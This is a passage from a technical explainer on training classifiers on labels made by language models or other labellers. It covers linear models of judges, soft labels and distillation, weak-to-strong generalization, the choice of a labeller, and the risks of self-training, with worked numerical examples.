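| Average of all 29, all patients | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.036 | 0.052 | −0.016 | −0.017 |
| Typical psychologist, one sample of 181 patients | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.029 | 0.098 | −0.069 | −0.067 |

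The small differences come from rounding and from multiplying averages.

The second row shows why a model of the average rating of all 29 psychologists was no more valid than the average itself (0.33 against 0.35). Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the first term was half as large as for a typical psychologist. It had also cancelled the random part of the departures from a linear rule. The remaining departures were more closely related to the diagnosis, so the model lost more validity by leaving them out.

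The average of 29 psychologists also beat the typical model of one psychologist, 0.35 to 0.31. A model of one psychologist removes that person's inconsistency but keeps their habits, whereas an average also cancels habits that differ from person to person. But as Goldberg pointed out, averaging requires all 29 to rate every patient. A model of the average needs their ratings only once and keeps most of the benefit.

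In the third row, the psychologists did better than their models. The linear rules were poor there, with a G of 0.24, and left out much of what the psychologists knew.

Goldberg had no repeated ratings of the same patient by the same psychologist, so the 29 psychologists' ratings can't show how much of a low Rₛ came from inconsistency and how much from consistently following a rule that isn't linear. Earlier research had found that linear models predicted such judgements about as well as the judges' own reliability allowed, which suggests that most of the unexplained part was inconsistency.

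### Did the gain come from the labels?

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, offered a different explanation, that almost any weighted sum of the right scores might have done as well as one with the psychologists' weights. Dawes and Corrigan tested this by building 10,000 linear models with random weights, fixing only the sign of each weight so that every score counted in the right direction. On Goldberg's patients, the random models had an average validity of 0.30, almost the same as the models of the psychologists. Giving every score an equal weight raised the validity to 0.34.

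The pattern was similar when psychology students predicted other students' grades. In one such study, the students' predictions had a validity of 0.33, compared with 0.50 for models of their judgments, 0.51 for random weights and 0.60 for equal weights.

Dawes therefore concluded that these models beat their labellers mainly because adding up relevant variables is a robust way to predict, and people are bad at combining them. This weakens the idea that the model distils the labeller's expertise. A successor can beat its labeller because its form suits the problem, even if it learned little from the labels beyond whether each feature should raise or lower the prediction. Learning those directions is still useful when nobody knows them in advance. Dawes did know them, so his random models used some human knowledge.

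The model's form can also make a successor less accurate than its labels. In a study by Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers judged 74% of the firms correctly, and models fitted to their judgements got 72% right. Dawes called this the only published case he knew of in which such models did worse than the people they were fitted to. Goldberg later noticed that many of the ratios had very skewed distributions, so he rescaled them and refitted the models to the same judgements. After this change, 72% of the models were more accurate than their officers.

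### What later reviews found

Later reviews found that models of judges usually do better than the judges. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered results from 259 task settings in 78 papers. The average validity was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models. The 0.64 is probably somewhat too high, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated it as G × Rₑ from published averages and did not test the models on new cases.

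The models' advantage over the judges was larger where the outcome was more predictable and the judges were less consistent, as the equation implies. It was also larger for judges with less expertise. It was smaller for judges who worked out the scores themselves than for those who were given them, perhaps because the former noticed things that the researchers had not recorded.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task. Over the remaining 52 tasks, the average gain in validity was 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.13. They count the model ahead in 42 tasks, though several of those gains round to zero. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts includes zero. However, an analysis that corrected for measurement error, on a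 slightly smaller set of tasks, found a larger gain for experts (0.22) than for novices (0.17), so it's unclear whether expertise reduces the gain.

These studies all used simple linear models, few features and human labellers. They show that smoothing can work without reference labels in training, but the gain may be much larger or smaller for a neural network trained on a language model's labels.

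### Probabilities as labels

So far, each class label has been a single answer, or *hard label*. A labeller can instead give a *soft label*, a probability for each class, such as 0.8 for "refund" and 0.2 for "no refund". Training a successor to match another model's soft labels is called *distillation*.

The ideal soft label is the true class probability. If 80% of the emails that look a certain way are refund requests, the ideal label for "refund request" is 0.8 on each of them. According to *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (Dao, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), Menon and colleagues (2020) proved that true class probabilities give a training objective with lower variance than hard labels drawn from them.

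The usual training loss for classifiers, *cross-entropy*, shows why. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the successor gives to the labelled class. Suppose the successor gives "refund" a probability of 0.6 on these emails. A hard label of "refund" then produces a loss of 0.51, and a hard label of "no refund" produces a loss of 0.92. Since 80% of the labels are "refund", the expected loss is 0.59. For a soft label, cross-entropy weights the two losses by 0.8 and 0.2, so the loss is 0.59 every time. Both kinds of label have the same expected loss and lead to the same best successor, but the soft label removes the random variation caused by sampling one class.

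The same luck affects each training step. The successor adjusts its score for "refund" in proportion to the label minus its current probability, which is 0.6 here. With hard labels, that difference is +0.4 on 80% of the emails and −0.6 on the other 20%, so one step in five moves the score in the wrong direction. With the soft label, the difference is always +0.2, the weighted average of the two.

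Even after the successor reaches the right answer of 0.8, hard labels keep pushing it by +0.2 or −0.8, while the soft label no longer moves it. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) proves this for training on small random batches, assuming the successor is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. It also finds that noise in the probabilities reduces the advantage of soft labels, and that enough noise removes it.

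Morad and colleagues therefore recommend Bayesian labellers, which account for uncertainty about their own weights and usually give more accurate probabilities. In their experiments, successors of Bayesian labellers were up to 4.27% more accurate than successors of ordinary ones, and their training was up to 30% less noisy. Both figures are best cases, so typical gains would be smaller.

### What inaccurate probabilities cost

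The probability a language model assigns to "refund" is its chance of giving that answer, which can be far from the true class probability. Using the model's probability as the soft label removes the variance from sampling but keeps the bias. A successor that matches this probability and outputs the more likely class still gives the label the model would give most often, even when that label is wrong.

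A labeller is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 80% of the emails it gives a probability of 0.8 are refund requests. Suppose it instead gives 0.95 to a group of similar emails, of which only 80% are refund requests. Each soft label then has a squared error of 0.15², or 0.0225. A hard reference label, which is always 0 or 1, has an average squared error of 0.16 as an estimate of the same probability, so a single soft label is much more accurate on average. But averaging labels across the group reduces the error in the reference labels and not the labeller's error, which is the same for every email. With eight emails, the average of the reference labels has an expected squared error of 0.02, which is already lower than the soft labels' 0.0225.

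This error would not change the successor's answer, because "refund" is the most likely label at either 0.95 or 0.8. It would matter if the shop issued refunds automatically above 0.9, since a fifth of those customers had not asked for one.

Dao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the successor's error that is the sum of two parts. One depends on the amount of data and the complexity of the models, and the other on the squared gap between the labeller's probabilities and the true ones. They describe how the labeller can underfit, because it is too simple or has trained too little to get the probabilities right, or overfit, by memorising its training data. If it overfits, its probabilities on those examples look better than they would on new ones, and a successor trained on the same examples learns from misleading labels.

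The remedy for overfitting is *cross-fitting*, which trains a labeller on one part of the data and uses it to label the other. It needs no extra labels. The remedy for underfitting uses reference labels to correct the soft ones, but the correction can have high variance. When the successor learns log probabilities, the basic correction adds (y − q)/q to the target for a class, where q is the labeller's probability and y is 1 if the item belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. If the labeller gives 0.01 to the correct class, the correction is +99. Dao and colleagues therefore use a weaker correction that leaves some of the bias. The two remedies improved successors' ranking of examples by up to 4% on five tabular data sets, and their accuracy by up to 1.5% on an image task where the labeller had overfitted.

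### Do soft labels add bias?

*Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict Menon's result. In its analysis, soft labels reduce variance but increase bias.

The two accounts measure bias against different targets. Zhou and colleagues treat the hard reference label as the truth, so a soft label of 0.8 adds bias even if 0.8 is the correct probability. Menon and colleagues use the true class probability as the target, so an accurate soft label adds no bias. Zhou and colleagues also assume the lower variance, citing earlier findings that distilled models are better calibrated and more stable when someone tampers with their inputs.

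Their experiments are more informative. They trained successors on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with two versions of the same labeller. One version had trained with *label smoothing*, which moves a little probability from the correct class to all the others. It was the more accurate labeller, at 76.55% against 75.61%, but it produced the less accurate successors:

| Distillation temperature | Successor of the ordinary labeller | Successor of the smoothed labeller |
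|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.79% | 74.62% |
| 4 | 74.92% | 74.59% |
| 6 | 75.10% | 74.46% |

(A higher distillation temperature makes the soft labels more even.) Without distillation, the same successor reached 73.26%, so both labellers helped.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call regularization samples, the training images on which the soft label influences training more than the reference label does. At temperature 6, there were 24,538 of these with the smoothed labeller and 17,408 with the ordinary one. Removing them all made the successors worse, so the researchers gave them less weight instead. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and label smoothing also changes a labeller's probabilities in other ways. But the experiment shows that a labeller's accuracy is a poor guide to the value of its soft labels.

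### Averaging several answers

A labeller that gives only answers can still supply something close to a soft label if the shop asks it the same question several times. If it answers "refund" four times out of five, the shop can use 0.8 as the probability of "refund". If the answers are numbers, the shop can use their mean.

In Cui and Pei's regression formula, averaging k independent answers per email cuts the successor's share of the variance from V × p/n to V × p/(kn). But the shop would get the same reduction by labelling k times as many emails once each, and the extra emails would also cover more kinds of request. Averaging makes more sense when the shop has run out of emails, or when the successor is flexible enough to memorise single labels. Even then, errors that the answers share limit the benefit.

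Neural networks may need averaging more than linear models do. Cui and Pei trained 1,000 successors at each of several noise levels to predict house prices. As label noise increased, the differences between linear successors grew roughly in proportion, while those between neural networks grew faster.

They also found that a successor trained on one sampled answer per input varies less than its labeller from one answer to the next, but that separately trained successors still differ considerably. The shop could find the uncertain emails by training two successors on fresh labels and seeing where they disagree.

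Their other proposal, *variance-weighting*, combines the labeller's estimate with the successor's and gives more weight to whichever varies less. If the two are independent and have variances of 4 and 1, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined variance is 0.8, the lowest that any weighting of the two can give.

But the lowest variance doesn't guarantee the lowest error. Suppose the labeller's estimates are right on average and the successor's are 3 minutes too high on average. The labeller's expected squared error is 4. The combined estimate is 2.4 minutes too high on average, so its expected squared error is 2.4² + 0.8, or 6.56. The successor has also learned from the labeller, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Cui and Pei report fewer hallucinations in language models trained with their two methods, but the guarantees they prove are for linear regression.

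### Which kind of label to use

One hard label per email is enough if the successor is fairly simple and the shop has plenty of emails, because the successor will average the labels across emails. A successor that can memorise individual labels needs a vote, an average or a soft label instead. If it matches those labels exactly, all three usually lead to the same answer on each email.

A successor that has to give similar emails the same answer can respond differently to a vote and a soft label. Suppose it cannot tell three emails apart and learns whichever answer has the most support:

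| Chance that the labeller is right on each email | Average chance | Modal labels that are right | Result with soft labels | Result with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 45%, 45% | 60% | 1 of 3 | right | wrong |
| 60%, 60%, 5% | 42% | 2 of 3 | wrong | right |

In the first row, the labeller splits almost evenly on two emails and is very reliable on the third. Soft labels keep that difference in confidence, which a vote discards. In the second row, the labeller is almost always wrong about one email, and a vote limits the damage to one label out of three. The shop should prefer votes if its labeller is sometimes confidently wrong, and soft labels if the labeller's confidence is a good sign that it is right. It can check which is true on the emails that already have reference labels and repeated answers.

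Averages of several answers behave like soft labels here. Single answers sampled at normal temperature do too, if there are enough similar emails. One-word answers at temperature zero behave like votes.

When a soft label is the better choice, a single call is enough to get one from the labeller's own probabilities. If the labeller reasons before it answers, averaging several complete answers is safer. The reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model reaches its final word, so the probability of that word may be close to 1 even if a second attempt would have ended differently. Such a label is in practice a hard label, and it doesn't show how much the labeller's answers vary.

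## Choosing a labeller for a given successor

Suppose the shop has chosen its successor but not its labeller. It could pay for a large language model, use a cheaper one, or write a few keyword rules. The most accurate labeller isn't always the best choice, because a successor may copy one labeller's mistakes more readily than another's. Experiments in which the labeller is much weaker than the successor show this most clearly.

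### Weak labellers and strong successors

In 2023, a team at OpenAI wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model as a stand-in for the people and a large one as a stand-in for the more capable system. Both had already gone through *pretraining*, the initial training on large amounts of text. The experiment had three steps:

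1. Train the small model further on reference labels for a task, and have it label new examples.
2. Train the large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on reference labels, to see how well it could have done.

Burns and colleagues took the large model's score when trained on reference labels as the ceiling, and measured success by how much of the gap between the labeller's score and that ceiling the successor closed. If the labeller scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the successor scores 75%, the successor has closed half of the gap.

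The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. Successors beat their labellers in almost every pairing, an effect the team named *weak-to-strong generalization*, but the gain depended on the task. On 22 yes-or-no text tasks, successors recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak labellers, and the largest successors often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, successors recovered almost nothing with the smallest labellers, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size. When predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, they usually recovered about 10%.

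The text tasks probably went well because the large model had already learned most of what it needed. In a related test on seven of these tasks, the largest models did about as well on many of them with five correctly labelled examples in a prompt as after full training on reference labels. In that case, the weak labels mainly have to show which task to do, and they can do that even if many of them are wrong.

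In chess, a labeller closer to the successor's size worked better. Burns and colleagues therefore built a chain in which each model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one. The final successor did better than one trained directly on the smallest model's labels, even though every label in the chain ultimately derived from that small model. The method helped only slightly on text tasks and not at all on preferences.

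### Where successors copied mistakes

The successors also learned some of their labellers' errors. In many cases they agreed with their labellers noticeably more often than the labellers were right, which is only possible if they repeated some mistakes. If a labeller is right on 70% of items and the successor agrees with it on 80%, at least 10 points of that agreement must be on wrong labels, so the successor has copied at least a third of the labeller's mistakes.

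The successor copied the labeller more as training went on. When the gap between the two models was large, the successor's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, even before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on text tasks and 5 more on preferences. Finding that moment requires reference labels. Burns and colleagues ruled out using them as cheating because people would not have them for a superhuman system. The shop has some reference labels, so it can use them to stop early.

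Larger successors copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models from limited data. In another experiment, which used artificial errors, successors improved more when the errors were harder to imitate.

The team also tried rewarding the successor for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest labeller and the strongest successor, this reward raised the typical share of the gap recovered on text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the successor copied fewer mistakes. When the models were close in size, the reward sometimes made results slightly worse.

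### The misfit inequality

In Burns's experiments, successors did better when they disagreed more with their labellers. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) explains why this can happen when the labels are numbers and the loss is squared error.

Let g be the true value, w the labeller's prediction and s the successor's. The labeller's error w − g is the sum of w − s and s − g. Squaring this and averaging over all emails gives

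E[(w − g)²] = E[(s − g)²] + E[(w − s)²] + 2E[(w − s)(s − g)]

The left side is the labeller's error. On the right are the successor's error, the average squared disagreement between the two models, which Charikar and colleagues call the *misfit*, and a cross term. Rearranging gives

successor's error = labeller's error − misfit + remainder

where the remainder is 2E[(w − s)(g − s)]. An email adds to the remainder if the label and the truth lie on the same side of the successor's prediction, and subtracts from it if the prediction lies between them.

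Charikar and colleagues prove that the remainder cannot be positive if three conditions hold:

- The successor fits the labels as closely as its form allows.
- Its form can express the truth.
- Its form can also express any blend of two functions that it can express.

The remainder cannot be positive. If it were, a small step from the successor's predictions towards the truth would also bring them closer to the labels. The last two conditions allow that step, so the successor would not have been the closest fit to the labels. The successor's error is therefore at most the labeller's error minus the misfit.

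For example, suppose two emails each take 10 minutes, and the labeller predicts 14 and 8. Its squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. The successor cannot tell the emails apart, so it predicts 11 for both. The misfit is 9, and the successor's error is 10 − 9, or 1.

### Averaging over possible labellers

Neural networks that classify text usually violate the condition about blends. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) drop all three conditions and extend the inequality to other losses, including the one behind cross-entropy. They do this by averaging over the labellers that training might have produced, and they derive an upper limit on the remainder.

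For a given successor, consider every labeller that could have led to it, and average their predictions according to how likely each one is. Under squared loss, the remainder is at most

2 × (successor's typical error) × (typical distance between the successor and that average)

where "typical" means the square root of the average square. The remainder is therefore zero if the successor predicts exactly what the average labeller would.

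We can treat the labeller that estimates 12 minutes half the time and 16 the other half, for an email that takes 10, as two equally likely labellers. If training on either one leads to a successor that predicts 14, the remainder is zero, because the average labeller also predicts 14. The labellers' expected error is 20, the misfit is 4 and the successor's error is 16, so training has removed the variance but not the bias.

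A successor that copied its labeller would also meet the condition. Only one labeller could have led to it, so the average is that labeller, and the remainder, misfit and gain are all zero. There is a gain only if the successor matches the average and differs from the labeller it learned from.

Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen in one example with linear labellers. A very large successor trained on n labels for inputs with d features, where n is less than d, improves on its labeller by B(1 − n/d), where B is the variance of each labeller weight. The example is extreme because, as the number of features grows, the part of the predictions that the labellers share becomes negligible next to the random part, so almost everything the successor leaves out is noise. A real labeller's predictions also contain useful information that the successor could lose.

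Xu and colleagues trained several labellers on separate parts of the data and averaged their predictions. Successors trained on the average had a lower loss than successors trained on a single labeller's predictions, mostly because their variance was lower. But on the Amazon reviews for which they measured bias and variance separately, bias was much larger than variance, and larger successors did better mainly because their bias was lower. Averaging over labellers cannot explain that gain. It may come from what the larger models learned in pretraining, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that existing theory does not quantify this effect.

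### Reversing the cross-entropy

The analysis also led Xu and colleagues to a different training loss. Ordinary cross-entropy weights the logarithms of the successor's probabilities by the labeller's probabilities. *Reverse cross-entropy* swaps the two sets of probabilities. If the labeller gives "refund" a probability of 0.6, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the successor also gives it 0.6. Reverse cross-entropy is then 0.51 times the successor's probability of "refund" plus 0.92 times its probability of "no refund", so it is lowest when the successor gives "refund" a probability of 1.

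A successor trained with the reverse loss learns which answer the labeller favours, even if the labeller favours it only slightly. In one test, Xu and colleagues made the labels less and less certain, until the two classes had probabilities of 0.5005 and 0.4995. Successors trained with the reverse loss stayed accurate, while the accuracy of those trained with the ordinary loss dropped sharply.

The benefit depended on the task. Xu and colleagues trained six pairs of models to judge which of two answers was more helpful, and six to judge which was more harmless. On helpfulness, where the successors were right only 66% to 71% of the time, the reverse loss beat the ordinary one in all six pairs. On harmlessness, where they were right 93% to 97% of the time, it won in only one. The better of two ways of mixing the losses beat the ordinary loss in all twelve pairs, by between 0.05 and 3.17 points.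 (Taking the better of two methods flatters the result somewhat.)

Like a vote, the reverse loss turns a slight preference into a firm answer, so it would help in example (a) and hurt in example (b).

### Mistakes that are costly to fit

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a successor corrects its labeller when it cannot fit the labeller's mistakes without making additional errors.

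Their condition concerns the neighbours of each item, such as paraphrases of the same email. Suppose the labeller gets an email wrong but labels most of its paraphrases correctly. A successor that gives paraphrases the same answer can reproduce the mistake only by getting the paraphrases wrong too, which would raise its training loss. If the labeller also gets the paraphrases wrong, the successor can copy the mistake without raising its training loss.

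Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a crude labeller. It called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. A successor that only counts words could learn this rule exactly and repeat every mistake. They instead trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents texts with similar meanings by similar numbers.

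| Reviews with a label | Labeller's error | Successor's disagreement with the labels | Successor's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 11% | 12% | 4% |
| Truly positive | 33% | 29% | 35% |

The successor corrected most of the labelling mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. Lang and colleagues used paraphrases to estimate how closely the wrongly labelled reviews were connected to correctly labelled ones, and found a much stronger connection for negative reviews (0.85 against 0.50). The result fits their theory, but two classes in one data set are little evidence, and their estimate can miss the groups of reviews with the weakest connections. The successor also did much better than guessing on reviews that contained neither word, none of which it had trained on, with error rates of 16% and 29%.

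This condition helps explain why Burns's larger successors copied fewer mistakes. A large model can fit almost anything with enough training, but if its pretraining has led it to treat two emails alike, it will need many examples to learn a labeller's mistaken distinction between them.

### A successor with better-suited habits

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes a similar effect in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. A labeller whose penalty is too small fits random noise in its training data. A successor with its own penalty can shrink that noise.

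In their model, the labeller's best penalty is the noise variance times the number of features, divided by the number of training examples. With a noise variance of 1, 500 features and 2,000 examples, it is 0.25. If the labeller's penalty is at or above its best value, a successor with the same kind of penalty can never do better than the labeller. If the labeller's penalty is below that value, a successor with more labels than features will do better if its own penalty is above zero but small enough. A successor with fewer labels than features may need a penalty within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty works.

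Moniri and Hassani then let the successor penalize some patterns less than others. If the patterns it penalizes least are close enough to the true one, it can beat even a labeller with the best possible ordinary penalty. They compare this to pretraining, which can make a model quicker to learn patterns that matter for the task. For the shop, a labeller's mistakes do less harm if the successor's earlier training makes those mistakes hard to learn.

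Moniri and Hassani also study a task with an easy part that is specific to it and a hard part that many tasks share. The labeller learns only the easy part. The successor has already learned the hard part in pretraining and picks up the easy part from the labels. They prove that one training step can leave the successor with some of both parts, but they do not prove that its error is then lower than the labeller's. They warn that too much training on the labels could make the successor forget the hard part, which would match the mid-training decline in Burns's experiments.

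### Disagreement can mean gain or loss

Disagreement between the successor and the labeller does not by itself show that the successor is better. For the two emails, the labeller predicted 14 and 8 minutes, and the successor predicted 11 for both. If both emails take 10 minutes, the successor reduces the error from 10 to 1. If they take 14 and 8 minutes, it raises the error from 0 to 9. The successor's misfit to the labels is 9 in both cases.

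Charikar and colleagues observed both outcomes. When the successor had the better internal representation of the data, its gain in accuracy was almost equal to the misfit, and when they swapped the two models, the new successor's loss in accuracy was almost equal to the misfit. The larger model did not always have the better representation. With little pretraining data, a two-layer network learned a better one than an eight-layer network, so the eight-layer network lost accuracy when it trained on the smaller network's labels.

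They also suggest choosing between labellers by training a successor on each one's labels and picking the pair with the smallest labeller error minus misfit. In a test with eight labellers that predicted a property of molecules, this rule picked the best successor, but it underestimated the successor's true error by 0.04 to 0.17 in all eight cases. The rule also requires reference labels to measure each labeller's error, and anyone who has those can use them to score the successors directly.

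With two classes, it is enough to check the examples where the models disagree. Exactly one model is right on each of these, and both make the same errors on the rest, so the successor is more accurate than the labeller exactly when it is right on more than half of the disagreements. If the two disagree on 10% of emails and the successor is right on 60% of those, its accuracy is 2 points higher.

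The shop can therefore compare the models by checking only emails on which they disagree. About 100 randomly chosen disagreements give the successor's share of right answers to within 10 points. In Lang's table, the successor seems to have been right on roughly four-fifths of its disagreements about negative reviews, but on slightly under half of those about positive ones. (These are approximations, because the table gives the worst of five training runs for each of the successor's two figures.)

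### Small classifiers trained on language-model labels

The shop's original plan reverses the roles, with a large language model labelling for a small classifier. The classifier has less knowledge of its own to correct mistakes in the labels, and it may also fail to learn distinctions that the labeller gets right.

Studies of this approach have reached different conclusions. According to Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, earlier work by Pangakis and Wolken and by Csanády and colleagues treated language-model labels as adequate substitutes for human ones, and focused on whether the resulting classifiers performed equally well. Lu and Smith also looked at how stable the classifiers were. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classifying text, on reference labels and on labels from two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion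 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each classifier five times:

| Task | Accuracy: reference labels | Accuracy: 3B labels | Accuracy: 7B labels | Same answer in all five runs: reference | Same answer: 3B | Same answer: 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 89.7% | 86.6% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% | 95.2% | 70.1% | 69.4% |
| Political stance | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 82.0% | 50.0% | 30.5% |
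| Offensive posts | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 88.5% | 47.4% | 77.5% |

The film-review results support the favourable view, since model-made labels lowered accuracy by less than one point, but the results on the other three tasks do not. The two conclusions therefore differ partly because of the task. A language model can easily judge whether a film review is positive, and the two classes are equally common. The political texts require finer distinctions, and some of their classes are rare.

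It also depends on what the researchers measure. Besides accuracy, Lu and Smith report *macro-F1*, which weights every class equally. On political stance, it fell from 79.4 with reference labels to 60.6 with the larger labeller and 41.9 with the smaller one. They read through the errors and found that the labeller and the classifier both did badly on rare classes. The classifier had learned the labeller's mistakes, as the successor did in example (a).

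The choice of labeller mattered too, but the larger one wasn't always better. Classifiers trained on its labels were 27 points more accurate on product categories and 5 points more accurate on political stance. On offensive posts, they were 3 points less accurate on average, but their accuracy varied so much between runs that this could be chance.

Lu and Smith found that accuracy stopped improving earlier with model-made labels than with reference labels. A learning curve from Csanády and colleagues shows the same pattern, so good overall performance in a study doesn't rule out an early plateau. Extra labels reduce the error from having too few examples, but they repeat the labeller's systematic mistakes. If the shop has reached the plateau, another 100,000 labels from the same labeller will not help much.

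The instability is harder to explain. On political stance, all five classifiers trained on the larger model's labels agreed on only 30.5% of texts. Lu and Smith suggest that small fluctuations in training matter more where the labeller's probabilities are far from the true ones. But the training-error term in their formula compares the classifier only with the labels, so wrong labels do not by themselves increase it. Similar texts may instead have had conflicting labels, with small differences in training deciding which label each classifier gave them. Whatever the cause, the shop should train several successors before it trusts the accuracy of one. Filtering the labels and combining repeated ones repaired only part of the damage.

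### A rule for choosing

With two classes, the successor's error has two sources, mistakes that it copies and correct labels that it overturns:

successor's error = (labeller's error × share of mistakes copied) + (labeller's accuracy × share of correct labels overturned)

Suppose the shop is choosing between three labellers. Labeller A makes most of its mistakes on emails that contain the word "voucher", a pattern the successor can easily learn. Labeller B makes more mistakes, but they follow no pattern the successor can learn. Labeller C makes very few mistakes, and the successor learns all of them.

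| | Labeller A | Labeller B | Labeller C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller's accuracy | 90% | 80% | 97% |
| Share of mistakes copied | 95% | 15% | 100% |
| Share of correct labels overturned | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Successor's error | 10.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

B produces a better successor than A despite being ten points less accurate. C beats both because it makes so few mistakes that a successor that copies all of them suffers little harm. The shop should choose the labeller that makes the fewest mistakes the successor will learn, provided the successor keeps most of the correct labels.

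Unlike a labeller's accuracy, a small trial can show which mistakes the successor will learn. The shop can have each candidate label the same few thousand emails, train a few successors on each set, and score them on held-out emails with reference labels. It should score rare requests separately. Mistakes that the successor already tends to make are especially likely to survive, and different language models often share mistakes, so a labeller from another company is not necessarily safer.

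The shop should also repeat the trial with half as many labels, because a successor may copy more mistakes as it trains on more data. If one labeller's successors copy a larger share of its mistakes when they train on more labels, a successor trained on all 100,000 will probably be worse than the trial suggests. When two labellers produce equally good successors in the trial, the shop should choose the labeller whose mistakes are scattered, because more labels will help average those mistakes out.

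## Repeating the process on self-made labels

After training a successor, the shop can use it to label a new batch of emails, train a second successor on those labels, and repeat the process for any number of rounds. Researchers call this *self-training*. Every label after the first batch is a *self-made label* (most papers say "pseudo-label"), meaning that an earlier version of the model being trained produced it.

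The idea dates back at least to a 1965 paper by Scudder, and in 1995 Yarowsky used it to identify which sense a word has in a given text. The best-known modern version is Noisy Student, from 2020, in which Xie and colleagues used an image classifier to label a large collection of unlabelled images, then trained the next classifier on those images. They added noise to the new classifier's training, for example by distorting the images, so that it had to do more than copy the previous classifier's labels.

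In practice, later rounds of training can improve a model further and then make it worse. They would change nothing if the first round removed all of the labeller's variance and kept all of its bias. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, explain why later rounds can have both effects in linear regression.

### A linear model that forgets

Their procedure has three steps:

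1. Fit a linear regression to n examples with noisy labels.
2. Draw n fresh inputs and label them with the current model's predictions.
3. Fit a new regression to those labels, then go back to step 2.

Refitting a model with no more weights than examples to its own labels would only return the same weights, as it did for the shop's handling-time regression. Wu and colleagues therefore study models with more weights than examples, where many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly and the procedure picks the smallest set.

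Repeatedly training a model on its own labels can erase what it learned earlier. Suppose a model gives two features the weights 3 and 2, and the only new email has a value of 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The model labels it 3. If the next model uses the smallest weights that reproduce this label, its weights are 3 and 0, so the second weight is lost.

Forgetting helps when it removes noise. The noise from the first labels is spread over all the weights, so with twice as many weights as examples, each round removes about half of its variance. The true pattern fades more slowly if it lies in a direction along which the inputs vary a lot, because almost any new batch of inputs will reveal it.

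In the simplest version of the model, the true pattern lies in one such direction. The inputs have variance s in that direction and variance 1 in every other. Write p for the number of weights, τ for p/n − 1, r² for the signal power (the squared length of the true weights) and σ² for the noise variance of the first labels. After t rounds, the systematic part of the error is

B_t = r²s × [1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1)]²

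The stochastic part starts at V_0 = σ²/τ + τsr²/(s + τ)² and then follows

V_t = V_(t−1)/(1 + τ) + τr² × s^(2t+1)/(s + τ)^(2t+2)

The risk, or expected squared error against the noise-free truth, is B_t + V_t. Each fit keeps only a fraction s/(s + τ) of the true pattern, so B_t grows from round to round. V_t shrinks towards zero, although each random batch of inputs adds a little new variance (the last term).

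With s = 25, p/n = 2, and both the signal power and the noise variance equal to 1, the recursion gives:

| Rounds of self-training | Systematic part | Stochastic part | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.18 |

Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. Training should stop after two rounds. After five, the model is worse than the one fitted to the noisy labels. As the number of rounds grows, the risk approaches 25, the risk of a model that predicts zero for every input.

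The growing bias in this table comes from repeatedly fitting too few examples, not from the labels. The first labels are right on average, and each later batch reproduces the previous model's predictions exactly. If the first labels came from a language model with its own bias, the recursion would give the model's distance from that labeller's average answer, not from the truth. Forgetting could then even help, if the model forgot one of the labeller's mistakes.

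### When the curve is not U-shaped

The best number of rounds depends on how much the true pattern stands out. With s = 4 and everything else unchanged, the risk is 1.32 at the start, 1.20 after one round and 1.36 after two, so the second round does harm. With s = 100, the risk is lowest after three rounds, at 0.29. As s grows without limit, the systematic part vanishes and every extra round helps.

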